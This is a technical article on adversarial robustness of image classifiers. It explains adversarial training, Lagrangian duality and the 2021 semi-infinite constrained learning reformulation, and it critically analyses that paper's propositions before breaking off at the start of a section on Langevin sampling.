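# Adversarial robustness as semi-infinite constrained learning

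## Adversarial training and the vocabulary of constrained optimization

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep predicting correctly when an adversary makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. The usual way to achieve it is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to cause as much error as possible. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) recasts adversarial training as an optimization problem with infinitely many explicit constraints and derives a new training method from the theory of such problems.

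### Classifiers, losses and risk

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each of $K$ classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The parameters are denoted $\theta$, and in a neural network they are the connection weights, often numbering in the millions. A loss function $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how badly the output fits the correct label $y$. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30.

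What one would like to minimize is the expected risk, the average loss over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which inputs and labels come:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

Because $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown, training minimizes the average loss over $N$ collected examples, on the assumption that this average is close to the expected loss. This procedure is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The loss on unaltered inputs is the clean loss, and the share of them that the classifier gets right is its clean accuracy.

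### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

A low clean loss says little about inputs that someone has tampered with. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the classification of a photograph by GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, with a perturbation no larger per pixel than the smallest step of an 8-bit image encoding. Inputs of this kind, almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones and yet misclassified, are adversarial examples. Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

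$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of FGSM to the high dimension of the input. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, an FGSM perturbation shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. On the MNIST handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM-altered images reduced the error on altered images to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size as a control, the error stayed between 86% and 90%. The effects of random noise mostly cancel across pixels, so a defence that samples its perturbations depends on sampling them from the right distribution.

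Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula. First fix a perturbation set $\Delta$, the changes $\delta$ that the adversary may add to an input. Usually $\Delta$ holds every $\delta$ whose entries all lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Then solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

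The quantity inside the brackets is the robust loss, the largest loss that any allowed perturbation of this input can cause. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. The formula is appealing because it covers every attack within $\Delta$, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the robust loss is small at an input, no allowed perturbation of that input fools the network.

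To approximate the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a small FGSM-like step and corrects it whenever it leaves the perturbation set:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\Delta$ is the projection, which replaces a point outside $\Delta$ with the nearest point in $\Delta$. Despite the name, the attack takes steps that increase the loss. Suppose that $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $\eta = 2/255$, and the perturbation of one pixel is $7/255$. If the gradient there is positive, the step moves the perturbation to $9/255$ and the projection returns it to $8/255$. If the gradient is negative, the step moves it to $5/255$ and the projection leaves it unchanged. Each step updates all pixels at once, and the attack then computes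 a new gradient. The superscript is the number of steps, so PGD²⁰ is the twenty-step attack.

Adversarial training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of examples, it runs PGD and then updates $\theta$ by ordinary gradient descent on the perturbed inputs. The repeated attacks make training slow. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) estimates that it typically takes more than ten times as long as normal training. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) still starts from this objective, with PGD inside it, as one of the main defences that work in practice.

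### Two difficulties

The guarantee in the min-max formula holds only if the inner maximum is computed, and PGD does not compute it. A deep network's loss is not concave in $\delta$. It has many local maxima, and an attack that follows the gradient stops at one of them with no proof that it is the highest. Robey and colleagues add that training a large network adjusts far more parameters than it needs, which is thought to be why gradient descent works so well there. The attacker adjusts only the pixel values, 3,072 numbers for an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, so gradient methods cannot be relied on to work as well.

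There is decent evidence that PGD does well anyway. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The local maxima it reached lay far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. Gradient methods are therefore unlikely to find a much better perturbation, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that an isolated higher maximum could exist where no gradient leads. A missed maximum is more worrying because researchers also evaluate their defences with variants of PGD. Robey (2024) observes in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that the random starts and step-size adjustments added to improve the attack undermine confidence in the measured robustness whenever testing and training use different attacks.

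Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a large network trained normally on CIFAR-10 classified 95.29% of clean test images correctly, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry's group, with the same architecture, classified 85.49% correctly. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that such a loss can be unavoidable. In their two-class problem, the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and one feature equals the label 95% of the time. A large number $d$ of other features are almost pure noise, each with variance 1 and an average tilted slightly towards the label. With $d = 10{,}000$ and a tilt of 0.03, each of these features barely predicts the label alone, but their mean predicts it more than 99% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses all the tilts,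 so a classifier that relies on the mean is wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift barely changes the first feature, whose values are $+1$ and $-1$.

So a classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by using features that the adversary controls. In this problem, the theorem limits robust accuracy (accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation) to at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and to at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%. More data does not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) gives a similar explanation for changes in environment rather than attacks: discouraging a model from using shortcuts that hold only in the training environment often lowers its accuracy there.

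For their proof, Tsipras and colleagues chose a distribution on which no classifier is both very accurate and robust, and researchers disagree about whether real images are like that. In the standard image benchmarks, the classes appear to lie farther apart than the perturbations reach. If so, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, and the difficulty is finding it. In Tsipras and colleagues' own experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most visibly on MNIST, and lowered it only as the training set grew. Whichever view is right, adversarial training does lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in practice, and a method that reduces this loss need not contradict the theorem.

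### Penalties with a fixed weight

The common remedy mixes a clean and a robust term in one objective and fixes their proportions in advance. The equal mix of Goodfellow and colleagues was already of this type; they report that their first guess at the proportion worked well enough that they looked no further. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, has a more careful derivation. It splits the robust error into the clean error and a boundary error, the probability that the classifier is right about an input but some allowed perturbation carries that input to the decision boundary. The training objective has a term for each:

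$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + w \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The second term compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the prediction on the clean one and ignores the label, so it penalizes instability rather than error. The weight $w$ sets the exchange rate, and Zhang and colleagues measured what it does:

| Weight $w$ | MNIST, clean (%) | MNIST, robust (%) | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, robust (%) |
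|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41 | 91.09 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 99.28 | 94.75 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 5 | 99.16 | 95.65 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

They describe the method as not very sensitive to the weight. That is fair for MNIST but hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 results, where clean accuracy drops by almost ten points over the same range of weights.

MART, introduced by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, varies the penalty from example to example. They had found that robustness depends disproportionately on the training images that a network misclassifies even without an attack. Leaving those images, 13% of the data, unperturbed during training cut the final robustness drastically, while doing the same to an equal number of correctly classified images hardly affected it. MART therefore trains on a loss at the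 perturbed input plus a TRADES-like instability penalty, and multiplies the penalty by one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class on the clean input. The penalty is thus heavy when that probability is low and almost disappears as it approaches one. However, the penalty's overall weight is still chosen by hand and fixed for all examples, and the objective has no separate clean-loss term.

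Robey and colleagues object to fixed penalties on two grounds. First, a good weight depends on the task, as the table shows, so each new application needs its own search. Second, as they read it, classical learning theory gives guarantees for the combined objective but not for its parts. For example, a combined loss of 1.0 at equal weights could be 0.2 clean and 0.8 robust, or 0.4 clean and 0.6 robust. Someone who needs the clean loss below 0.3 cannot set that limit directly with a fixed penalty and can only try different weights and check the resulting loss.

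### Lagrangians, multipliers and duality

Constrained optimization has a language for such requirements. Take the problem of minimizing $x^2$ over all numbers $x$ that are at least 1. The answer is plainly $x = 1$, with value 1. The requirement, written so that a positive number means a violation, is $1 - x \le 0$. The Lagrangian adds the violation to the objective with a weight $\nu \ge 0$:

$$L(x, \nu) = x^2 + \nu(1 - x).$$

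Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, define the Lagrangian as the objective plus a weighted sum of the constraint functions, with one weight per constraint. These weights are called dual variables, or Lagrange multipliers.

Now drop the constraint and minimize $L$ over all $x$ for a fixed $\nu$. Setting the derivative $2x - \nu$ to zero gives $x = \nu/2$, and putting this back in leaves a function of $\nu$ alone:

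$$g(\nu) = \nu - \frac{\nu^2}{4}.$$

The dual problem is to maximize $g$ over $\nu \ge 0$. The maximum is at $\nu = 2$, where $g(2) = 1$ and the minimizing $x$ is 1. Solving the dual problem here gives both the optimal value and the solution of the original, or primal, problem.

Half of this agreement, known as weak duality, holds for every constrained minimization. If $x$ satisfies the constraint, then $\nu(1-x)$ is zero or negative, so $L(x,\nu)$ is at most $x^2$. Minimizing over all $x$, including those that break the constraint, can only lower the result further. Hence $g(\nu)$ never exceeds the primal value for any $\nu$; at $\nu = 1$ and $\nu = 3$, it equals 3/4. Sagnol (2019), in *Convex Optimization*, notes that the inequality can be strict even at the best $\nu$. The remaining difference is the duality gap, and strong duality means that this gap is zero. Boyd and Vandenberghe show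 that strong duality holds for a convex problem if some point satisfies the constraints strictly (Slater's condition), as $x = 2$ does here.

Training neural networks is not a convex problem, and without convexity a duality gap arises easily. Suppose there are only two classifiers. The first has robust loss 1 and clean loss 1, the second has robust loss 2 and clean loss 0, and the clean loss may not exceed 1/2. Only the second satisfies this constraint, so the primal value is 2. The Lagrangian is $1 + \nu/2$ for the first and $2 - \nu/2$ for the second. The smaller of the two is largest at $\nu = 1$, where both equal 3/2, so the dual value is 3/2 and the gap is 1/2. Because the classifiers tie at this multiplier, minimizing the Lagrangian may well return the first, which violates the constraint.

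The optimal multiplier measures how sensitive the best value is to the constraint, which is why textbooks also call it a shadow price. In the first example, tightening the requirement from $x \ge 1$ to $x \ge 1.01$ raises the best value from 1 to 1.0201. The increase is about twice the change of 0.01 in the requirement, matching the optimal multiplier $\nu = 2$. A requirement that doesn't affect the optimum, such as $x \ge -1$, has multiplier 0.

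In these terms, a penalty method minimizes a Lagrangian with a multiplier fixed in advance. In the first example, $\nu = 1$ gives the minimizer $x = 1/2$, which violates the constraint, and $\nu = 3$ gives $x = 3/2$, which satisfies it but makes the objective larger than necessary. Only $\nu = 2$ gives the correct solution, and maximizing the dual function is a way to find this value without guessing.

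### The 2021 reformulation

Alexander Robey, George Pappas, Hamed Hassani and Alejandro Ribeiro of the University of Pennsylvania, with Luiz Chamon of the University of California, Berkeley, published the reformulation at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. According to Robey, he and Chamon formulated the problem and proved the results together, and Robey alone ran the experiments. The reformulation addresses the two difficulties separately. For the first, it uses the fact that the robust loss at an input is at most $t$ exactly when the loss under every allowed perturbation is at most $t$. This replaces the maximum with infinitely many constraints, hence the term "semi-infinite". The multipliers of those constraints form a probability distribution over perturbations, and training can sample from it instead of searching for the worst case. For the second, the reformulation seeks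 the most robust classifier among those whose clean loss stays below a chosen limit $\rho$, and the training algorithm adjusts the multiplier of that limit automatically.

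## From a worst-case perturbation to a distribution of perturbations

### One constraint for every perturbation

Suppose an adversary can perturb an image in only three ways, which cause losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The robust loss is the maximum, 0.9. It is also the smallest $t$ that is at least as large as each of the three losses. Writing the problem this way replaces the maximum with three constraints. Textbooks call this the epigraph form, after the region on or above the graph of a function.

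Give each constraint a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$, and the Lagrangian is

$$t + \lambda_1(0.2 - t) + \lambda_2(0.5 - t) + \lambda_3(0.9 - t) = t\,(1 - \lambda_1 - \lambda_2 - \lambda_3) + 0.2\lambda_1 + 0.5\lambda_2 + 0.9\lambda_3.$$

Since $t$ is unrestricted, we can make the Lagrangian arbitrarily negative whenever the bracket is nonzero, by choosing a large $t$ of the opposite sign. The minimum over $t$ is therefore finite only when the bracket is zero, which means the weights sum to 1. Non-negative weights that sum to 1 are probabilities, and the Lagrangian reduces to the average loss under them. The dual problem is to choose the probabilities that maximize this average. The solution puts all the probability on the third perturbation, giving an average loss of 0.9.

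Robey and colleagues take the same steps for a continuum of perturbations and for the whole data distribution at once. Each labelled input gets its own bound $t(x,y)$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[t(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) \le t(x,y) \;\text{ for almost every } (x,\delta,y).$$

For a single labelled input and a fixed network, this is a semi-infinite program in the classical sense, with infinitely many constraints on one unknown number. Over a continuous data distribution, the bounds form a function, so there are infinitely many unknowns too. "Almost every" allows exceptions whose total volume is zero. When $\Delta$ is a ball or a cube, no such exceptions can occur because the loss is continuous in $\delta$. If the loss exceeds $t$ at one perturbation, it also exceeds $t$ throughout a small region around that perturbation,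 and this region has positive volume.

The multipliers are now a non-negative function $\bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)$, and an integral replaces the sum. With $\pi(x,y)$ for the density of the data, the Lagrangian is

$$\int t(x,y)\Big[\pi(x,y) - \int_\Delta \bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)\,d\delta\Big]dx\,dy \;+\; \int \bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\,dx\,d\delta\,dy.$$

As before, $t$ is free and enters linearly, so the minimum over $t$ is minus infinity unless the bracket is zero for almost every labelled input. That condition fixes the total weight on the perturbations of $(x,y)$ at $\pi(x,y)$. Dividing by it gives

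$$\lambda(\delta|x,y) = \frac{\bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)}{\pi(x,y)},$$

which is non-negative and integrates to 1 over $\Delta$. It is a perturbation distribution, a probability density over the allowed changes to one labelled input. Proposition 3.1 of the 2021 paper is the resulting equality:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big] \;=\; \min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda(\delta|x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]\Big].$$

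For some exponent $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, the $p$-th power of the loss must have a finite integral, and so must the $q$-th power of each density, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. This keeps the integrals in the Lagrangian finite. The loss already meets this condition because Robey and colleagues assume it lies between 0 and some largest value $B$.

The equality lets one maximize an average loss that is linear in $\lambda$, however many local maxima the network's loss has in $\delta$. But the unknown is now much larger. For a CIFAR-10 image, one has to find a function of 3,072 variables instead of 3,072 pixel changes. The reformulation therefore helps only if one can derive the function, or at least its shape, from theory without a search.

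Robey and colleagues point out that any transformation $G(x,\delta)$ can replace $x+\delta$. The derivation doesn't depend on the perturbation being added to the input. For example, if $\delta$ is the angle of a rotation, $\lambda$ is a density over angles.

### Data augmentation and distributional robustness

An average never exceeds a maximum, so any fixed $\lambda$ gives a lower bound on the robust loss. Several familiar training methods minimize such a bound. If $\lambda$ is the same Gaussian for every input, truncated when $\Delta$ is bounded, the right-hand side of Proposition 3.1 becomes ordinary training on noisy images. Robey and colleagues also include Cutout, which blanks out random patches of an image, CutMix, which replaces patches, and generative models that turn a few random numbers into a perturbation. In this view, random data augmentation is adversarial training without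 the maximization over $\lambda$. Robey and colleagues argue that optimizing the distribution should bring larger gains than choosing it by hand.

Proposition 3.1 covers only distributions that have densities, and some of these examples don't. Cutout picks one of finitely many patches, so its perturbations of a given image follow a distribution of point masses. A generative model with few random inputs has all its outputs on a surface of zero volume. The equality would still hold if the class were enlarged to all probability distributions, but then a point mass on the worst-case perturbation would solve the maximization, which brings back the original problem of finding that perturbation.

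Robey and colleagues mention distributionally robust optimization as another special case, for a suboptimal choice of $\lambda$, though their appendix works out only the augmentation examples. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the largest expected loss over a set of candidate data distributions. The full problem, with the optimal $\lambda$, already has this form. Adding a perturbation drawn from $\lambda$ to each labelled input produces a new data distribution, so maximizing over $\lambda$ searches through the distributions that an adversary can create by moving each input within $\Delta$. Moro and Chamon (2024) make this link explicit in *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning*. They train neural networks to satisfy an equation at every point of a region, and they use the same Lagrangian to turn the worst error over the region into the largest expected error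 over densities on it.

### The best density under a cap

A loss simple enough to integrate by hand shows what the maximization over $\lambda$ does. Take a single input with a one-dimensional perturbation between $-1$ and $1$, and let the loss be

$$\ell(\delta) = 1 - \delta^2.$$

The worst case is $\delta = 0$, with loss 1. It falls at zero because of the formula used here, and its location doesn't matter for what follows. Under the uniform density, the average loss is 2/3. The average rises as the density concentrates more of its probability near zero.

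To make the question of the best density well defined, one can limit the concentration. A convenient measure is the squared norm, $\int_\Delta \lambda(\delta)^2\,d\delta$. The uniform density on a set of volume $v$ has squared norm $1/v$, so a large value means that the probability sits in a small volume. No density on $\Delta$ has a squared norm below one over the volume of $\Delta$, which is 1/2 in the example. With a cap $\kappa$ above that minimum, the problem is

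$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \int_\Delta \ell(\delta)\lambda(\delta)\,d\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \int_\Delta \lambda(\delta)\,d\delta = 1, \quad \int_\Delta \lambda(\delta)^2\,d\delta \le \kappa.$$

This is a convex problem however irregular the loss is, because the network is fixed and only $\lambda$ varies. The uniform density satisfies the cap strictly, so Slater's condition holds and the duality gap is zero. Let $\mu$ be the multiplier of the first constraint and $\gamma/2$ that of the cap (the division by two only tidies the result). The Lagrangian is then an integral over $\delta$ plus a constant, and one can maximize the integrand separately at each $\delta$. The height $\lambda$ of the density at that point should maximize

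$$\ell(\delta)\,\lambda - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lambda^2 - \mu\lambda \quad\text{over } \lambda \ge 0.$$

When $\gamma$ is positive, setting the derivative $\ell(\delta) - \gamma\lambda - \mu$ to zero gives $\lambda = (\ell(\delta)-\mu)/\gamma$ where the loss exceeds $\mu$. Where it does not, the best height is zero. With $[z]_+$ for the larger of $z$ and 0,

$$\lambda(\delta) = \frac{\big[\ell(\delta) - \mu\big]_+}{\gamma}.$$

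So a perturbation has no chance of being drawn if its loss is below $\mu$, and above $\mu$ the density is proportional to the loss minus $\mu$. Once one of the two constants is known, the other follows because the density must integrate to 1.

This is the formula of Proposition 3.2, where each labelled input has its own $\mu(x,y)$ and $\gamma(x,y)$. To treat the inputs one at a time, Robey and colleagues use a theorem of variational analysis that lets them move the maximization inside the expectation over the data. The theorem requires a class of functions in which combining one family of densities for some inputs with another family for the rest gives a result that still belongs to the class. Perturbation densities meet this requirement because each input's density must separately integrate to 1. Robey and colleagues also conclude from the formula that the best distribution is neither Gaussian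 nor the same in all directions. Strictly, its shape depends on the loss, so it is uneven wherever the loss is uneven.

In the example, write the cutoff as $\mu = 1 - a^2$ with $a$ between 0 and 1. The loss exceeds it for $\delta$ between $-a$ and $a$, and the density is an inverted parabola on that interval:

$$\lambda(\delta) = \frac{[a^2 - \delta^2]_+}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \int_{-a}^{a}(a^2 - \delta^2)\,d\delta = \frac{4a^3}{3}.$$

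Two more integrals give a squared norm of $\kappa = 0.6/a$ and an average loss of $1 - a^2/5$.

| Distribution of $\delta$ | Cutoff $\mu$ | Scale $\gamma$ | Squared norm $\kappa$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on $[-1,1]$ | – | – | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Closed form, $a = 1$ | 0 | 1.333 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Closed form, $a = 0.5$ | 0.75 | 0.167 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| Closed form, $a = 0.1$ | 0.99 | 0.00133 | 6 | 0.998 |
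| Point mass at 0 (no density) | – | – | infinite | 1 |

The closed form gives the highest average loss possible under a given cap. For example, the uniform density on the interval from $-0.417$ to $0.417$ also has a squared norm of 1.2, but its average loss is 0.942 rather than 0.95. The multiplier is also a shadow price, as usual. Raising the cap from 1.2 to 1.21 raises the best average loss by about 0.0008, which is 0.01 times $\gamma/2$.

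Robey and colleagues single out the case $\mu = 0$, in which the density is simply proportional to the loss:

$$\lambda(\delta) = \frac{\ell(\delta)}{\int_\Delta \ell(\delta')\,d\delta'}.$$

The paper calls the density proportional to the loss over-smoothed and regards it as a suboptimal approximation. Its training algorithm uses this density anyway, because nobody knows the right $\mu$ and $\gamma$ in advance and a density with a cutoff is hard to sample in high dimension. However, the density proportional to the loss is exactly optimal when the cap equals its own squared norm, which is 0.6 in the example. It is too smooth only for higher caps. For caps between 0.5 and 0.6, the optimal $\mu$ is negative and the best density is even flatter.

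In the opposite limit, as $\gamma$ goes to zero, the cutoff rises towards the maximum loss, the interval around the peak shrinks, and the density approaches a point mass at the worst-case perturbation. Robey and colleagues call densities near this limit under-smoothed. If one caps the height of the density instead of its squared norm, the optimal density is uniform over the most damaging fraction of perturbations, and its average loss is the conditional value at risk. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses this measure to train for robustness to most perturbations rather than all.

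### No density reaches the worst case

Every closed-form density in the table has an average loss below 1, and this is no accident of the values of $a$. For any density on $[-1,1]$, the shortfall from the worst case is

$$1 - \int_{-1}^{1}(1-\delta^2)\,\lambda(\delta)\,d\delta = \int_{-1}^{1}\delta^2\,\lambda(\delta)\,d\delta.$$

The factor $\delta^2$ is positive except at $\delta = 0$, and a density gives a single point no probability. The shortfall is therefore positive for every density, although it can be arbitrarily small. The maximization over $\lambda$ in Proposition 3.1 therefore has a supremum of 1 but no maximum.

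This contradicts how the 2021 paper presents its result. Robey and colleagues write a maximum over densities, observe that the class contains no point masses, and infer that the optimal distribution is non-atomic, meaning that no single point has positive probability. The inference holds if an optimal density exists, but none does when the worst case is a single perturbation. In that case, the maximum is attained only if the class is expanded to include point masses.

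The gap in the argument for Proposition 3.2 is in its first step, where Robey and colleagues fix a labelled input and assume that some density $\lambda^\star$ solves the maximization. Its squared norm is finite, so they cap the squared norm at a number at least that large, which changes nothing because $\lambda^\star$ satisfies the cap. The rest of the proof is the convex calculation above. But in the example no density solves the maximization, and any cap changes the answer. The best value is 0.95 with a cap of 1.2 and 0.998 with a cap of 6.

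The formula still fails when the loss has a flat top. Suppose the loss in the example is cut off at 0.75, so that it is the smaller of $1-\delta^2$ and 0.75. Every density on the interval from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ then reaches the maximum. The closed-form density does not, because for $\gamma > 0$ the cutoff $\mu$ must lie below 0.75, and the density then extends a little beyond the flat top, to perturbations with losses between $\mu$ and 0.75. (The density that does reach the maximum corresponds to $\gamma = 0$, where the formula breaks down.) The same reasoning applies to any continuous loss on a ball or a cube unless the loss is constant there. Proposition 3.2 is therefore false for the maximization without a cap in essentially every case of interest, though it is correct for the maximization with a cap, as long as the cap is tight enough to matter.

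Robey and colleagues came close to noticing this. They remark that as $\gamma \to 0$, the density approaches the point mass that would recover the original inner maximum, and they say $\lambda^\star$ need not be atomic because $\gamma > 0$. The same condition also keeps the average loss below the maximum. Robey's 2024 thesis restates both propositions in the same form, with a maximum over densities and a non-atomic optimum.

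### What a tolerance repairs

With a small correction, replacing the maximum over $\lambda$ by a supremum, the equality in Proposition 3.1 holds. It can be proved directly, without linear programming duality, which is more delicate when there are infinitely many variables. No average can exceed the maximum loss. For the other direction, let $\tau > 0$ be any tolerance and let $\mu$ be the maximum loss minus $\tau$. The density proportional to $[\ell-\mu]_+$ is positive only on perturbations whose loss exceeds $\mu$, so the average loss under it also exceeds $\mu$ and is therefore within $\tau$ of the maximum.

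Moro and Chamon state the result in this form. For every tolerance, there is a cutoff below the supremum such that the density proportional to the loss in excess of the cutoff has an average loss within the tolerance of the supremum. They credit the proof to the 2021 paper, but they start from a sequence of densities whose average losses approach the supremum, instead of an optimal density, and derive the cap from that sequence. They mistakenly set the cap to the smallest squared norm among the members of the sequence up to the one that meets the tolerance. If the first member is uniform, that cap admits only the uniform density. Using the squared norm of the last of these members would fix the error, and the direct argument above avoids it.

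It is less clear what remains of the most quotable claim in the 2021 paper, that finding worst-case perturbations is "not essential" to solving the adversarial training problem. There is a reading on which it is true. Suppose that, for every $\theta$, the average loss under the chosen densities is within $\tau$ of the robust loss. Write $S(\theta)$ for the former and $R(\theta)$ for the latter, both averaged over the data, so that $S \le R \le S + \tau$. If $\hat\theta$ minimizes $S$ and $\theta^\star$ minimizes $R$, then

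$$R(\hat\theta) \le S(\hat\theta) + \tau \le S(\theta^\star) + \tau \le R(\theta^\star) + \tau.$$

A trainer who never once draws an exact worst case can still end up within $\tau$ of the best possible robust loss.

The condition on $\tau$ is essential, though, and it is demanding. Suppose one classifier has the loss $1 - \delta^2$ from the example and another has a constant loss of 0.9. The constant classifier is more robust, because its worst-case loss is 0.9 and the other's is 1. Training on the over-smoothed densities would still select the other classifier, whose average loss is only 0.8. With $a = 0.5$, the averages are 0.95 and 0.9, so training would correctly select the constant classifier. The selection becomes wrong when $a$ exceeds about 0.71. A density that is too smooth can thus lead to the wrong network even if the sampling and the optimization over $\theta$ are perfect.

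If the tolerance $\tau$ is small, nearly every sampled perturbation must be close to the worst case. When the average loss is within $\tau$ of the maximum, the probability of drawing a perturbation whose loss falls short of the maximum by $10\tau$ or more is at most one in ten, since otherwise the average would be lower. The theory removes the need for an exact maximizer, which PGD doesn't find either, but sampling from $\lambda$ still requires a search for damaging perturbations.

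### How much over-smoothing costs

Both groups of experiments use $\mu = 0$, far from the small tolerances for which the theory gives a guarantee. For that choice there is an exact expression for the average loss. Let $m$ and $s^2$ be the mean and the variance of the loss when $\delta$ is uniform on $\Delta$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda}\big[\ell(\delta)\big] = \frac{\int_\Delta \ell(\delta)^2\,d\delta}{\int_\Delta \ell(\delta)\,d\delta} = m + \frac{s^2}{m}.$$

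In the example, $m = 2/3$ and $s^2 = 4/45$, which gives 0.8 as before. The over-smoothed density improves on uniform noise by the variance of the loss divided by its mean, so it helps little unless the loss varies a lot from one random perturbation to the next.

The differential equations of Moro and Chamon are favourable in this respect. Their networks must satisfy an equation at every point of a region with two or three dimensions, typically one of space and one of time, and the loss at a point is the squared error in the equation there. Moro and Chamon choose $\mu = 0$ because the resulting density is smooth and is positive wherever the error is nonzero, and they leave higher cutoffs to future work. They draw the points with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes random moves and is more likely to accept those that lead to larger losses. For an equation that describes a quantity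 carried along at speed 50, their method had an average error of 3.74% over ten runs. A standard network trained on uniformly drawn points had an error of 56.5%, and one trained with an existing heuristic for finding high-error points had 29.0%.

On an easier problem, a reaction–diffusion equation, uniform points did better instead, with an error of 0.745% against 1.82% for their method. Their method also used about five times as much computation. It adapts the weights of the losses during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sampling. Still, a density proportional to the loss seems to be a usable substitute for the worst case when the dimension is this low.

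For inputs with as many dimensions as images, the average loss can be far below the worst case. In $d$ dimensions, the example's loss becomes $1 - \|\delta\|^2$ on the ball of radius 1. The average loss is $2/(d+2)$ under the uniform density and $4/(d+4)$ under the over-smoothed one. For $d = 1$ these are the earlier values of 0.667 and 0.8. For $d = 3{,}072$, as in CIFAR-10, they are 0.00065 and 0.0013, while the worst case is still 1. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, far from the peak, so the average stays small even when the higher-loss perturbations get more weight. A higher cutoff would bring the average back to 0.95, but only if the cap on the density's squared norm grew by a factor with nearly 2,000 digits.

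Unlike this loss, the loss of a real network does not vanish at the surface of the ball, and damaging perturbations often lie at the edge of $\Delta$ rather than in the middle. But the formula $m + s^2/m$ holds for any loss, and $s^2$ stays small because the effects of random noise mostly cancel across pixels. Exact samples from the over-smoothed density would then be barely more harmful than plain noise, and in Goodfellow's control experiment, training on noise gave almost no protection.

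The gradients point the same way. Training holds the sampled perturbations fixed while it updates $\theta$, so for one labelled input the average update direction comes from

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big] = \frac{\int_\Delta \ell\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell\,d\delta}{\int_\Delta \ell\,d\delta} = \frac{1}{2\int_\Delta \ell\,d\delta}\,\nabla_\theta\int_\Delta \ell^2\,d\delta.$$

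Up to a positive factor for each example, this is the gradient of the average squared loss under uniform noise. The method would therefore be a form of random data augmentation with a squared loss if it sampled exactly and used a single loss function throughout. If it produces robust image classifiers, the most likely explanation is how the algorithm draws its samples and how far they depart from the intended density.

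## Sampling perturbations with Langevin dynamics

### Following the gradient of the log-density

Robey and colleagues call their training algorithm DALE, for Dual Adversarial Learning. For each training image, it has to draw a perturbation from the density proportional to the loss. The denominator of that density is an integral over all of $\Delta$. For a CIFAR-10 image, the integral runs over 3,072 variables, so even a grid with two values per variable would have $2^{3072}$ points. Averaging the loss over random perturbations could estimate the integral, but knowing the density at a given point doesn't show where the density is high.

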